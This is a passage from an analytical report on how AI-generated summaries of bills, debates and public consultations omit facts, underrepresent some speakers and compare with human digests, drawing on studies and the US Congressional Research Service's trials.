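| Kahl and colleagues | Patient charts | 46 comments on 147 summaries | 5 comments |
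| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* | Emergency visits | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
| Asgari and colleagues | Clinical text | 3.45% | 1.47% of sentences |
| Bedi and colleagues | Radiology findings | 9.3% of source sentences | 6.6% of summary sentences |
| Bedi and colleagues | Notes from hospital stays | 61.0% of source sentences | 8.5% of summary sentences |
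| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | Medication histories | 10 of 2,160 data points | 36 of 2,160 data points |
| Zhong and colleagues | Meetings | 6% to 20% of reference points | 42% to 45% of claims |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Chatbot conversations | 29.7% of summaries missed a turn | 70.3% of summaries |

These rates are not comparable across rows. The 61% comes from records that averaged 359 sentences, which the model cut to a tenth of their length. That implies each summary omitted about 219 important sentences on average, far more than it contained. Many of these probably repeated one another, since hospital staff copy old notes forward, but the definition of "important" used for labeling must also have been broad. The radiology texts were about eight sentences long, so the model had to leave out much less.

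The figures for meetings also need care, because Zhong and colleagues checked claims against a list of reference points, most of them drawn up by AI. A claim that is true to the transcript may fail the check because it isn't on the list. Of the three models they compared, GPT-5.1 covered the most points (94%). GPT-4.1 mini covered the fewest (80%) and had slightly higher accuracy, though the accuracy differences could be due to chance.

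Omission rates for legal summaries are harder to find. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites research on the risk that summaries miss or misrepresent critical facts. It aims to show people checking the summaries both omissions and unsupported claims.

Most of the models in the table are at least a generation old, so current models may omit less. Many of the omissions were also harmless, and individual errors in the emergency summaries had a low potential for harm on average. AI summaries don't always omit more than human ones. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), raters preferred the AI's summary to the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had not left out important information.

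### Why omissions are hard to catch

The missing exemption is harder to catch than a false statement, such as the claim that inspectors will test generators every month, because the summary contains nothing about it for a checker to look up. To find the exemption, a checker has to read the bill, decide which parts matter and compare them with the summary, which is most of the work the summary was meant to save.

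LLM judges also have difficulty detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They asked judges to rate both versions against the transcript. A judge that always rates the flawed note lower scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Asking several times or rewording the prompt made little difference. One judge already in commercial use had been instructed not to count omissions as errors, but deleting that instruction did not help.

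Turning the open question "Is anything missing?" into many closed ones helped more. The researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. This caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the deleted fact elsewhere, for example when a doctor's conclusion cited a finding that was no longer in the examination section.

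People may find omissions no harder to catch than other errors, but they are not very good at catching either. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of each type.

### COVERAGE-TRACE

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) presents a test for missing facts that doesn't require searching the summary for them. The test changes a fact in the source, leaves the summary as it is, and measures how much less likely the summary becomes.

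To do this, a model reads the source and calculates the probability of each token in the finished summary, given the source and the tokens before it. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the summary's score, ℓ. The researchers then replace one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and calculate the score again. The difference is:

Δ = ℓ(summary, given the original source) − ℓ(summary, given the altered source)

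Suppose "fewer than 40 beds" in the bill becomes "fewer than 60 beds". A summary that mentions the 40-bed exemption now conflicts with its source, so its score might fall from −1.20 to −1.35, a Δ of 0.15. The committee's page never mentions the exemption, so its score might fall only from −1.10 to −1.11, a Δ of 0.01. A small Δ therefore suggests an omission.

The researchers tested this on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries. The summaries in each pair were nearly identical, but only one contained the target fact. Some omissions were losses of detail. In one pair, for example, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools became "a large share".

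The results are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) scores. AUROC is the probability that the method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary that lacks its fact than to one that contains it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. With one alteration per fact, four small open models scored 0.713 to 0.779. Averaging over up to three alterations raised the range to 0.764 to 0.825. The best text-only method, an entailment model that tested whether the fact followed from the summary, scored 0.640.

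The method responds to the right part of the source. Scores fell to between 0.533 and 0.553 when the researchers used alterations meant for other items, and were close to chance when they deleted an unrelated passage. The method also worked better on some kinds of facts than others. With a single alteration, one model scored 0.888 on quantities, 0.766 on qualifications and 0.719 on the reasons for decisions.

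In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the method responds to meaning or only to wording. They reworded the passages without changing the facts, then subtracted the effect of the rewording from the effect of changing the fact. On the 76 pairs with usable paraphrases, this lowered the AUROC of the single-alteration scores from between 0.713 and 0.779 to between 0.591 and 0.624. At that level, the method ranks a random pair correctly about six times in ten, compared with five for guessing. Much of its apparent sensitivity to facts was therefore sensitivity to wording. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the ranking of the two summaries. The method might wrongly report the exemption as missing if a summary worded it differently. The drop in AUROC may be somewhat exaggerated, because software wrote the paraphrases and some may have changed the meaning slightly.

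Even with a perfect version, someone would first have to name the fact to check. The aide could have used it to find out whether the summary reflected the 40-bed exemption only if he or she already knew to ask about it.

### Finding facts nobody has named

Lin and colleagues use doctors' past summaries to decide which facts to look for in an AI summary. They trained a small model on records of 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences doctors would include when summarizing a patient's stay. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to include, and an LLM checks which of these are missing from the AI summary. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents.

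The two clinicians reviewed 250 facts, which were this system's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when an LLM judged importance instead. The review included no decoys, so we don't know how readily the clinicians would have agreed to any suggestion. Nobody measured how many omissions the system missed. The system learns doctors' habits, so it will probably rank a fact low if doctors usually leave out that kind of fact. A legislature could try the same approach with an archive of bill digests, but the tool would rarely suggest missing exemptions if the digests rarely mention them.

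Bedi and colleagues' system flags source sentences that seem important and are missing from the summary. The institution chooses what share of the true omissions may go unflagged, and the system sets its thresholds so that, on average, it doesn't exceed that share. Three clinicians tried it in 75 reviews. They found 50% of the omissions without help, while they or the system found 79% when they used it, and the reviews took no longer.

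The drawback is the amount of text to check. At a tolerance of 15%, the system flagged about a quarter of the sentences in the radiology texts but 62% to 72% of those in the three longest kinds of document. For the notes from hospital stays, that came to 236 sentences per patient, more than six times the length of the summary.

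## Representation: whose positions survive in summaries of debates and consultations

Omissions do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same people. If summaries of many hearings leave out care-home residents more often than care-home owners, legislators will get a lopsided idea of who wants what. This is inclusion bias, a systematic tendency to leave out some speakers or groups more than others. Hallucination bias is a systematic tendency to misreport some groups more than others, for example by attributing to residents things they never said. Researchers have to compare many summaries to detect either bias, because the omissions and mistakes in a single summary could have affected a particular group by chance.

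*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes fairness to social groups from coverage of opinions. A summary of a consultation on a bill could quote as many residents as owners and still leave out every resident who opposes the bill.

### What would count as fair

Suppose the generator bill reaches the full chamber of 100 members. Ten speak, nine for the bill and one against, and the 90 who stay silent all support it. The dissenter has read page 47 and points out that the exemption covers most of the state's care homes. An LLM then summarises the debate in 300 words.

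| Rule for dividing the space | Words for the dissenter |
|---|---|
| Equal space per speaker | 30 |
| In proportion to numbers (1 member in 100) | 3 |
| By strength of argument | Perhaps 150 |

Equal space for each speaker is easy to check, and here it gives the dissenter enough room to make her point. But it uses 270 words on nine speeches that may say much the same thing, and a party can get more space by sending more speakers.

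Giving each position space in proportion to its support tells readers what most members think, but three words are too few to explain the exemption. It also gives more space to anyone who can inflate the numbers. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, describes a University of Edinburgh study of a UK consultation on vaping. The health department had identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and almost all of the bots opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans.

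Dividing the space by strength of argument favours the dissenter, since hers is the only speech that might change a vote. But someone has to judge strength. If she had opposed the bill because she believed that generators cause blackouts, her argument would have merited fewer than 30 words. An LLM that makes this judgement decides which arguments matter before most readers have seen them.

It seems best for a summary to state how many speakers took each side. In a 300-word summary, "Nine members spoke for the bill and one against" takes nine words and leaves 291 for what they argued. The summary can then include each distinct argument once, without rating any of them. This doesn't suit every purpose, because voters who want to know what their own representative said need a summary that comes closer to treating speakers equally.

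### Speakers in the European Parliament

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Eoghan Cunningham, James Cross and Derek Greene tested whether summaries represent speakers equally accurately regardless of their language, their party or when they speak. They used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period they chose because the Parliament later stopped publishing the official translations they needed.

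Ordinary similarity scores are a poor test of whether a summary preserves each speaker's position. In the researchers' toy debate, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 on a standard measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62.

The researchers therefore scored each speaker separately. They had a language model, Qwen3, reconstruct a given speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compared the reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. BERTScore's recall estimates how much of the speech reached the summary, so low recall for a group points to inclusion bias. Its precision estimates how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker is in the speech, so low precision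 points to hallucination bias. In the toy debate, this method scored the swapped opinions at 0.50 and the paraphrase at 0.56. Three experts checked Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

Five other LLMs wrote the summaries, 2,000 in all. Each model summarised every debate in four ways:

- **Direct:** the model summarised the whole transcript at once.
- **Direct, with a request for fairness:** the instructions also told the model to give all speakers equal attention.
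- **Speech by speech:** the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations), then combined these summaries.
- **Speech by speech, then by theme:** the model summarised each speech in the same way, then wrote separate summaries of all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals, and combined those four.

The table compares the direct and thematic methods. The scores are calculated from the study's regression coefficients and run from 0 to 1.

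| Model | First speech, direct | Middle speech, direct | Last speech, direct | First speech, thematic | Middle speech, thematic | Last speech, thematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
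| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With the direct method, Claude Sonnet 4 represented the opening speaker more than twice as well as one in the middle. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, gave more weight to speakers at the end and left out many middle speakers entirely. GPT-5 was a partial exception, as speaking order had only a mild effect on its summaries. This is the same neglect of mid-document content, but here it leaves particular politicians out of the summary.

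Asking for equal attention did not significantly reduce the speaking-order bias in any model. It also made GPT-5 less accurate overall, lowering its score for the first speech from 0.50 to 0.32.

The thematic method reduced the bias in all five models, though with the Claude models some of the reduction came from representing the opening speakers less well. The method's extra stage seems to matter a great deal, because combining the speech summaries without it did little to reduce the bias in the Claude models and made it worse in the small ones. Phi-4's score for the last speech rose to 0.55, while its score for the middle stayed at 0.08. An institution that only summarises each speech and then combines the summaries may therefore gain nothing.

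Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse, especially in languages with few Wikipedia articles, which the researchers used as a proxy for the amount of training text. The gap was clear in the Claude models, though smaller than the effect of speaking order. The thematic method mostly did not remove it, and it persisted even when the models worked from the official English translations. Those translations may explain part of the gap, because the Parliament often translated through a third language. The scoring software is also less reliable in less common languages, so some of the gap may be measurement error.

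The Claude models represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others, and so did Phi-4 once the thematic method stopped it from ignoring most of the middle of the debate. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning the summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers said. They didn't clearly misreport those speakers' opponents more often, so this is inclusion bias rather than hallucination bias. The party analysis adjusts for speaking order but not for what people said. Speeches with concrete proposals may be easier to summarise, and some parties may make more such speeches. The study also has no human-written summaries for comparison, so we can't tell whether a parliamentary clerk would have done better.

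Even a small gap between parties matters to a legislature that summarises hundreds of debates a year. If a model dropped speakers at random, all parties would lose out about equally often, but a consistent tilt disadvantages the same parties every time.

### Whether the arguments survive

A summary could name every speaker and still make a contested proposal look popular. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by scoring proposals instead of speakers.

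The researchers begin with the numbered provisions that the Parliament is debating. An LLM decides whether each argument in the transcript supports, attacks or is unrelated to a provision or an earlier argument. Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and every argument with 0.2. Supporting arguments push a provision's strength towards 1, and attacking ones towards 0. The researchers then do the same with the summary and compare the strengths.

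If the arguments do not attack or support one another, the calculation is short. With *s* supporting and *a* attacking arguments:

support = 1 − 0.8ˢ

attack = 1 − 0.8ᵃ

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − attack)

Suppose three members defend the small-homes exemption and three attack it. Support and attack are both 0.488, so the exemption's strength is 0.5. If a summary keeps all three defences but only one attack, the attack score falls to 0.2 and the strength rises to 0.64. Even if every sentence in the summary is faithful, the exemption looks stronger than it did in the debate.

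Researchers had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku each summarise two European Parliament debates. They counted how often a provision with net support in the debate still had net support in the summary, and likewise for net opposition. Sonnet preserved this balance for 26% of provisions in one debate and 53% in the other, and Haiku for 19% and 47%. The four summaries had nearly the same BERTScores, between 0.82 and 0.84.

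One provision called for the EU to continue its Better Regulation programme. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary had five supporting arguments and six attacks, but Haiku's kept only three supporting arguments and one attack, so its readers would have thought almost everyone agreed.

These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. Many provisions had a strength close to 0.5 in the debate, so a tiny shift could tip them from net opposition to net support. Haiku, which sorted the arguments, is also error-prone. On a test set, it matched the human labels 68% of the time, and the human coders agreed with each other on only 77% of pairs. Some of its decisions look doubtful, such as counting a remark that the report responded to problems in the internal market as support for Better Regulation. Still, most of the errors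 in the summaries of the second debate made contested provisions look more popular than they were, as leaving out a lone dissenter would.

Summaries of public opinion also represent unusual views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 LLMs summarise the opinions of 1,000 Americans on tariffs and of another 1,000 on how AI changes life. A scoring model trained on human ratings estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. When software picked out the unusual opinions instead, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

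Randomly chosen groups of the same relative size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. The gaps are small, though, and the scoring model is rough (its correlation with people's ratings is about 0.48). The two definitions of a minority picked out almost entirely different people. Many who felt alone in their opinion had said something quite common, while the person who argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race didn't think that was a minority view.

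### Sorting consultation responses into themes

Several legislatures use AI tools on this kind of material. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a family of tools called Ulysses that, among other tasks, sorts citizens' comments on bills. Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments. The UK government has its own tool, Parlex, which officials use to search what members of Parliament have said.

The best-documented tools are for public consultations, in which a government invites comments on a plan. The UK government runs about 600 a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built Consult to help officials analyse the responses. For each question, Consult drafts a list of themes, such as "cost" or "safety". Officials edit and approve the list, and then an LLM labels each response with the themes it mentions. Officials can see how many responses mention each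 theme and open those responses.

Evaluators usually score the labels with F1, which combines the share of the reviewers' themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewers accepted, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tests Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tool.

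| Comparison | Did people see the tool's labels first? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and reviewers, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult and reviewers, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Two reviewers with each other, disability benefits | Yes | 0.71 |
| Transport tool and researchers | No | 0.75 |
| Transport tool and reviewers, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

The Incubator for AI correctly concludes that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other, but the study's design made this likely. Both reviewers started from Consult's labels and changed the ones they disliked. When two people separately edit the same draft, each version is often closer to the draft than to the other version. The transport tool's scores suggest that seeing the labels first matters, although its two tests used different questions and the tool was improved before the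 live test.

The tools nevertheless seem good at counting common themes. In the disability consultation, themes moved an average of half a place in the ranking when reviewers' labels replaced Consult's. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. Officials can use some of the time saved to read responses.

It is less certain that the tools treat groups equally. *Could using AI to filter Government consultation responses lead to "algorithmic silencing"?* (Tirraoro, 2026) raises this worry on behalf of neurodivergent people who respond to consultations on special educational needs. Consult's F1 score was nearly the same for people who reported a disability or health condition (0.819) and those who did not (0.815), which is somewhat reassuring. But that comparison puts all disabilities together, so it could miss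 a problem that affects only autistic people, for example. The transport department also found no consistent bias across groups in labelling, but it did not test whether its tool was less likely to turn some groups' concerns into themes.

### Rare but important submissions

A consultation on a generator bill might receive 15,000 responses, including letters from three electricians warning that the type of generator the bill requires can leak carbon monoxide into bedrooms. If "carbon monoxide" isn't on the summarization tool's list of themes, the tool may label their letters "safety", along with 4,000 responses about blackouts. The final report would then correctly list safety as a common concern but omit the electricians' warning.

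Consult has had trouble detecting missing themes. In the Scottish evaluation, it used the label "Other", meant for responses that fitted no theme, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were slips or a way to mark negative comments. When the reviewers looked again, they often found that the missing idea had been on Consult's original long list of themes but was lost when the list was shortened.

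In the disability consultation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200 of the 70,738 in the main test. The evaluators took this as a sign that the list had no common gaps, which seems fair. But their ranking test excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. On a question with 5,000 responses, a point that 249 people made would not have counted. The ranking test therefore provides almost no evidence about warnings like the electricians'.

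Alongside the main themes, the transport department's tool extracts a separate list of "golden insights", which only a few people may have mentioned but which could matter a lot for policy. Officials then review both lists. In live consultations, the tool had found 90% of the golden insights on the final lists before this review.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because officials checked the lists against a random sample of responses. Someone who read 200 of the 15,000 letters at random would have only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the three from electricians. A golden insight that both the tool and the sample missed would never reach the final list, so it wouldn't count as a miss. When researchers drew up themes without seeing the tool's output, the tool found 75% of their main themes overall, and 57% to 85% depending on the question. The department did not run this test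 for golden insights.

Human analysis has the same weakness. Analysts often build their list of themes from the first 100 or 200 responses they read, and in very large consultations they sometimes never read the rest. A tool that processes every letter might at least find the electricians'.

Better accuracy won't settle how much weight to give three letters out of 15,000. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, tried four ways of using AI to read 63 United Nations documents and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. In its guidance, the transport department warns officials that a more common theme isn't necessarily more important to a decision, since the people who respond to a consultation aren't a representative sample of the public. Its tool can also flag responses that show technical expertise, so that an official reads the electricians' letters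 in full, however few there are.

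## Compared with what: human digests, unread documents and professional standards

The main objection to the single-point-of-failure argument is that human digests also contain errors and omissions, and that without a digest most documents go unread. Analysts who face 15,000 consultation responses, for example, may read the first 200 and never open the rest. An AI tool's error rate therefore means little unless we know what its readers would have had instead.

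Without the AI page, the nine members might have had a skilled human digest of the generator bill, a rushed one or none at all. A legislative lawyer who spent a day on the bill would almost certainly mention the exemption on page 47, so the AI page is a poor substitute for her digest. An aide with 20 minutes before the meeting might read the opening clauses, skim the rest and miss the exemption too, so the AI page is about as good as his digest and much cheaper. With no digest, the members would know only the bill's title, and the AI page at least tells them about the inspections and fines.

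A digest could still leave members worse off than no digest. A member who knows she has read nothing might ask the sponsor whether the bill exempts anyone, but after reading a tidy digest she may see no need to. Trials that score only the quality of summaries don't measure this effect.

### The backlog in Congress

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), a nonpartisan agency within the Library of Congress, writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov, the public website for US federal legislation. A 1970 law requires summaries of bills that reach the floor, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* in the newsletter First Branch Forecast. The article also says that congressional staff work under tremendous time pressure and have little opportunity to search several agencies' websites for an answer.

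Twelve analysts write the bill summaries. In May 2026, the acting Librarian of Congress, Robert Newlen, told senators that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress and that this was more than the team could manage (FedScoop, *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*). The Library of Congress (2026) counted 5,407 published summaries in fiscal 2025. If the team was the same size then, each analyst averaged about 450, or nearly two every working day. Even at that pace, thousands of bills have a late summary or none.

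Bills that reach the floor seem much more likely to have a summary. Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools* (2026) reports that about 97% have one, usually a day before floor action. That article is an AI summary of a hearing, carries a warning that AI makes mistakes, and wrongly places the hearing before a subcommittee. The 97% figure needs checking against the video. But FedScoop's report of the hearing omits the figure, so the AI account gives readers without time for the video something the journalist's account doesn't.

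### What CRS tested

CRS turned to AI because of the backlog. In March 2024 Newlen, then its interim director, told a House panel that CRS was looking at developing five models to help with bill summaries. He added that Politico's AI summaries "did not pass the test" when CRS checked them, according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

Karen Donfried, the current director of CRS, described its own results to the same House committee on 25 June 2026. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that CRS tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* adds that CRS employees reviewed 3,000 summaries, so fewer than about 90 passed. Six summaries of each bill would have produced about 6,000, so staff reviewed about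 half that number.

FedScoop describes tests over two years. According to First Branch Forecast, however, Donfried's written testimony places the testing in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, and the two years refer to when the products came out. CRS used free versions of popular platforms. Donfried gave few other details about the method, so it is unclear what instructions the models received or whether reviewers knew the summaries came from AI.

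If the written testimony is right, the newest models in the trial were from about the same generation as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Some committee members still nodded, apparently taking the 3% as support for their doubts about AI in general. They had received a one-line digest of the trial without the facts they needed to interpret it.

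Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps* (2026) reports that Newlen had earlier described the tests as mixed, with "some models successful, some not". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because even if one product wrote all of the roughly 90 passing summaries, and each product wrote 500, its pass rate would have been only 18%.

### Would human drafts pass?

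Part of the explanation may be that a summary had to meet four standards at once. If a draft had a 42% chance of meeting each standard independently, it would have only a 3% chance (0.42⁴) of meeting all four. A draft with a 90% chance on each would still fail about a third of the time. Real failures probably overlap, since an inaccurate summary is often irrelevant too, but a strict combined test can make mediocre drafts look almost worthless.

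Summarizing a bill is also harder than shortening it because, as Donfried explained, the summary must describe how the bill would change existing law. For example, one proposal in the Library of Congress budget request would make a national preservation board permanent by striking the words "through fiscal year 2026" from a law on preserving sound recordings. A model given only the proposal can report the deletion faithfully, but it needs the existing law to explain its effect.

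Donfried reported no comparison with human drafts. CRS analysts' first drafts would surely pass far more than 3% of the time, because a team that publishes nearly two summaries per person per day can't be rewriting almost all of them, but the actual rate is unknown. CRS sends its research products through review by colleagues, supervisors and a central office, which would be unnecessary if first drafts were always fit to publish.

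A failed draft may still be useful. An analyst might need five minutes to correct one and two hours to replace another, yet both count as failures in the 3% figure. Drafts can also add work. The congressional lawyers spent longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would have spent writing them. To learn whether AI could reduce the backlog, CRS would have to record how long its analysts took to bring each draft up to standard.

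CRS has meanwhile turned to smaller tasks. In the exchange published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried said AI might not produce a summary "out of the gate" but could tell analysts which bills were heading to the floor. CRS has identified seven such uses within its summary-writing process. It has also asked for about $1.6 million for five data specialists, software and cloud hosting. Donfried said a model trained on legislative data, on a platform the Library wants funded, could later write summaries.

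Legis1 reported that CRS planned a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Reviewers would learn more from the comparison if CRS included unlabelled drafts by its own analysts.

### What staff use in the meantime

When CRS declines to publish an AI summary, members of Congress may read one from another source. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) reports that the House has conditionally approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro for its staff, and that the Senate offers versions of the first three. The Senate's sergeant-at-arms requested $2.8 million for licences in fiscal 2027. Wilson (2026) testified to House appropriators that approving new technology in the House can take more than a year.

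Some offices have built their own tools. Representative Keith Self's team has one that summarises newly introduced bills and recommends floor strategies for less than a dollar per analysis, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. Zachary Florman, a communications director for another member, used Gemini 3.1 Pro in his spare time to build a bot that summarises bills and lists page numbers so readers can check the summaries.

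Others check less. One of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's amendment summaries reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Anyone who had read the summary closely before sending it would probably have deleted those words. Luna said afterwards, the day before the CRS hearing, that "most staff" use AI, but it isn't clear how typical this lapse is.

For many bills, the choice is between an AI summary that an expert has corrected and one that an aide generated five minutes before a meeting. A high standard for official summaries protects the reputation of CRS, but it protects members less if they read the unofficial ones instead.

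### Trials with a human comparison

In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), ran a small trial in which Llama 2 70B and ASIC staff each summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who didn't know AI was involved gave the human summaries 61 of 75 possible points (81%) and the AI ones 35 (47%). Three of the five assessors said afterwards they had suspected AI. Critics of AI summaries still cite this result, but it concerns five documents and a model from 2023.

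Even at the time, the result depended on the task. In *Adapted large language models can outperform medical experts in clinical text summarization* (Van Veen et al., 2024), ten doctors compared summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They judged the best model's summaries as good as the experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. The researchers had first adapted the models to the task, and most of the texts were much shorter than a parliamentary submission. CRS gave no sign of having adapted its free chatbots in this way.

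Results were closer for longer medical records. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Christopher Williams and colleagues (2025) compared AI summaries of 100 hospital stays with summaries written by doctors. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each one rated their overall quality about equally. The AI summaries were more concise but less comprehensive, and averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for the doctors'. The doctors had written theirs during ordinary work, so 1.82 is a useful estimate of how many errors busy professionals make per summary. Reviewers considered the risk of harm low for both, though higher for the AI summaries.

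The best guide to recent models is the comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which raters usually preferred the human summary. But these included official summaries and published abstracts, which people usually write with care. An institution that can get work of that quality has good reason to keep using it. The study didn't include a hurried aide's notes, which would probably have done worse.

### A hundred reports

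People write better digests than AI tools do, but they can cover fewer documents. Suppose an agency receives 100 reports, each with ten key facts. An AI tool digests them all and misses 10% of the facts, so staff can learn 900. Human writers miss only 5%, but they have time for just 20 reports, so staff can learn 190. The agency therefore learns almost five times as much from the AI digests, provided somebody reads all 100.

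Suppose that ten of the reports each contain one decisive fact, such as an exemption or a safety warning. If the AI's misses are scattered randomly, it will catch about nine of the ten. But if its misses cluster among the decisive facts, it could miss eight of them and 92 ordinary ones, and its overall miss rate would still be 10%.

| Digests | Key facts learned, of 1,000 | Decisive facts learned, of 10 |
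|---|---|---|
| AI, misses scattered | 900 | 9 |
| AI, misses clustered | 900 | 2 |
| Human, with all ten decisive reports among the 20 | 190 | 9.5 |
| Human, with 20 reports chosen at random | 190 | 1.9 |

If misses are clustered and the reports are well chosen, the human digests are the better choice when one decisive fact is worth more than about 96 ordinary ones. Few facts are worth that much, but a warning that generators can leak carbon monoxide into bedrooms is easily worth more than 96 inspection dates.

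In the table's last row, staff can't tell which reports are important. They catch about as few decisive facts as the AI does at its worst, and they learn far less overall. Most of the human advantage in this example comes from choosing the right reports.

Errors in AI summaries are likely to cluster somewhat in practice, because the summaries easily lose exemptions and unusual opinions. Human digests can also fail to convey the most important fact, as the Columbia briefing did.

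The agency can also combine the two methods. If people digest the 20 reports they consider most important and the AI covers the other 80, staff can learn about 916 facts, including an average of 9.5 decisive ones, even with clustered misses. CRS plans a version of this, in which AI identifies the bills heading to the floor so that analysts can concentrate on them. This seems a sensible place to start because an analyst can check the AI's list against the announced floor schedule.

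### Choosing the comparison

A skilled human digest is the right comparison when an important decision depends on one document and somebody has time to read it properly, or when an institution publishes the summary under its own name. Both are true of bills about to reach the floor. If CRS analysts already summarise nearly all of these bills, replacing their summaries with worse ones would leave Congress less informed, no matter how many other bills the AI could summarise.

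For routine briefings on a deadline, the fair comparison is with what staff produce under the same deadline. A tool that makes more errors than a legislative lawyer may still make fewer than an aide with 20 minutes. An institution can test this cheaply by taking 50 old briefings, generating an AI version of each, and asking people who know the sources to count the errors in both without knowing which is which.

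For material that nobody would otherwise read, the alternative to an AI summary is no digest at all. CRS already seems to accept this comparison for public comments on proposed regulations, since its staff have an AI tool to summarise them. The same comparison applies to most of the bill backlog. Donfried said that CRS mainly needs help with bills that don't reach the floor, and a clearly labelled AI draft could be useful for those even if it would fail the four-part test. CRS has a fair reason to hesitate, because readers treat what it puts on Congress.gov as authoritative. A label and a link to the full text would reduce that problem, though some readers would ignore both.

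The right comparison can also change quickly. Congressional leaders sometimes add the text of a neglected bill to a large spending package shortly before a vote. A draft summary that was better than nothing while the bill sat in committee may then be the only account members read, and an analyst needs to replace it before they vote.

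## Substitution: when the summary is read and kept in place of the source

A summary substitutes for its source when people read or keep it instead of the source. The nine legislators read the one-page summary and never opened the bill, though any of them could still have opened it the next day. If a firm keeps the AI notes of a meeting and deletes the recording, nobody can check the notes against it later.

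In orientation, the opposite of substitution, the summary helps a reader decide which parts of the source to read. If one member had read the summary page, wondered what counts as a care home and looked up the bill's definitions, the page would have served as orientation. She might also have come across page 47. So whether a summary will substitute for its source depends on what the reader does next, not just on the text.

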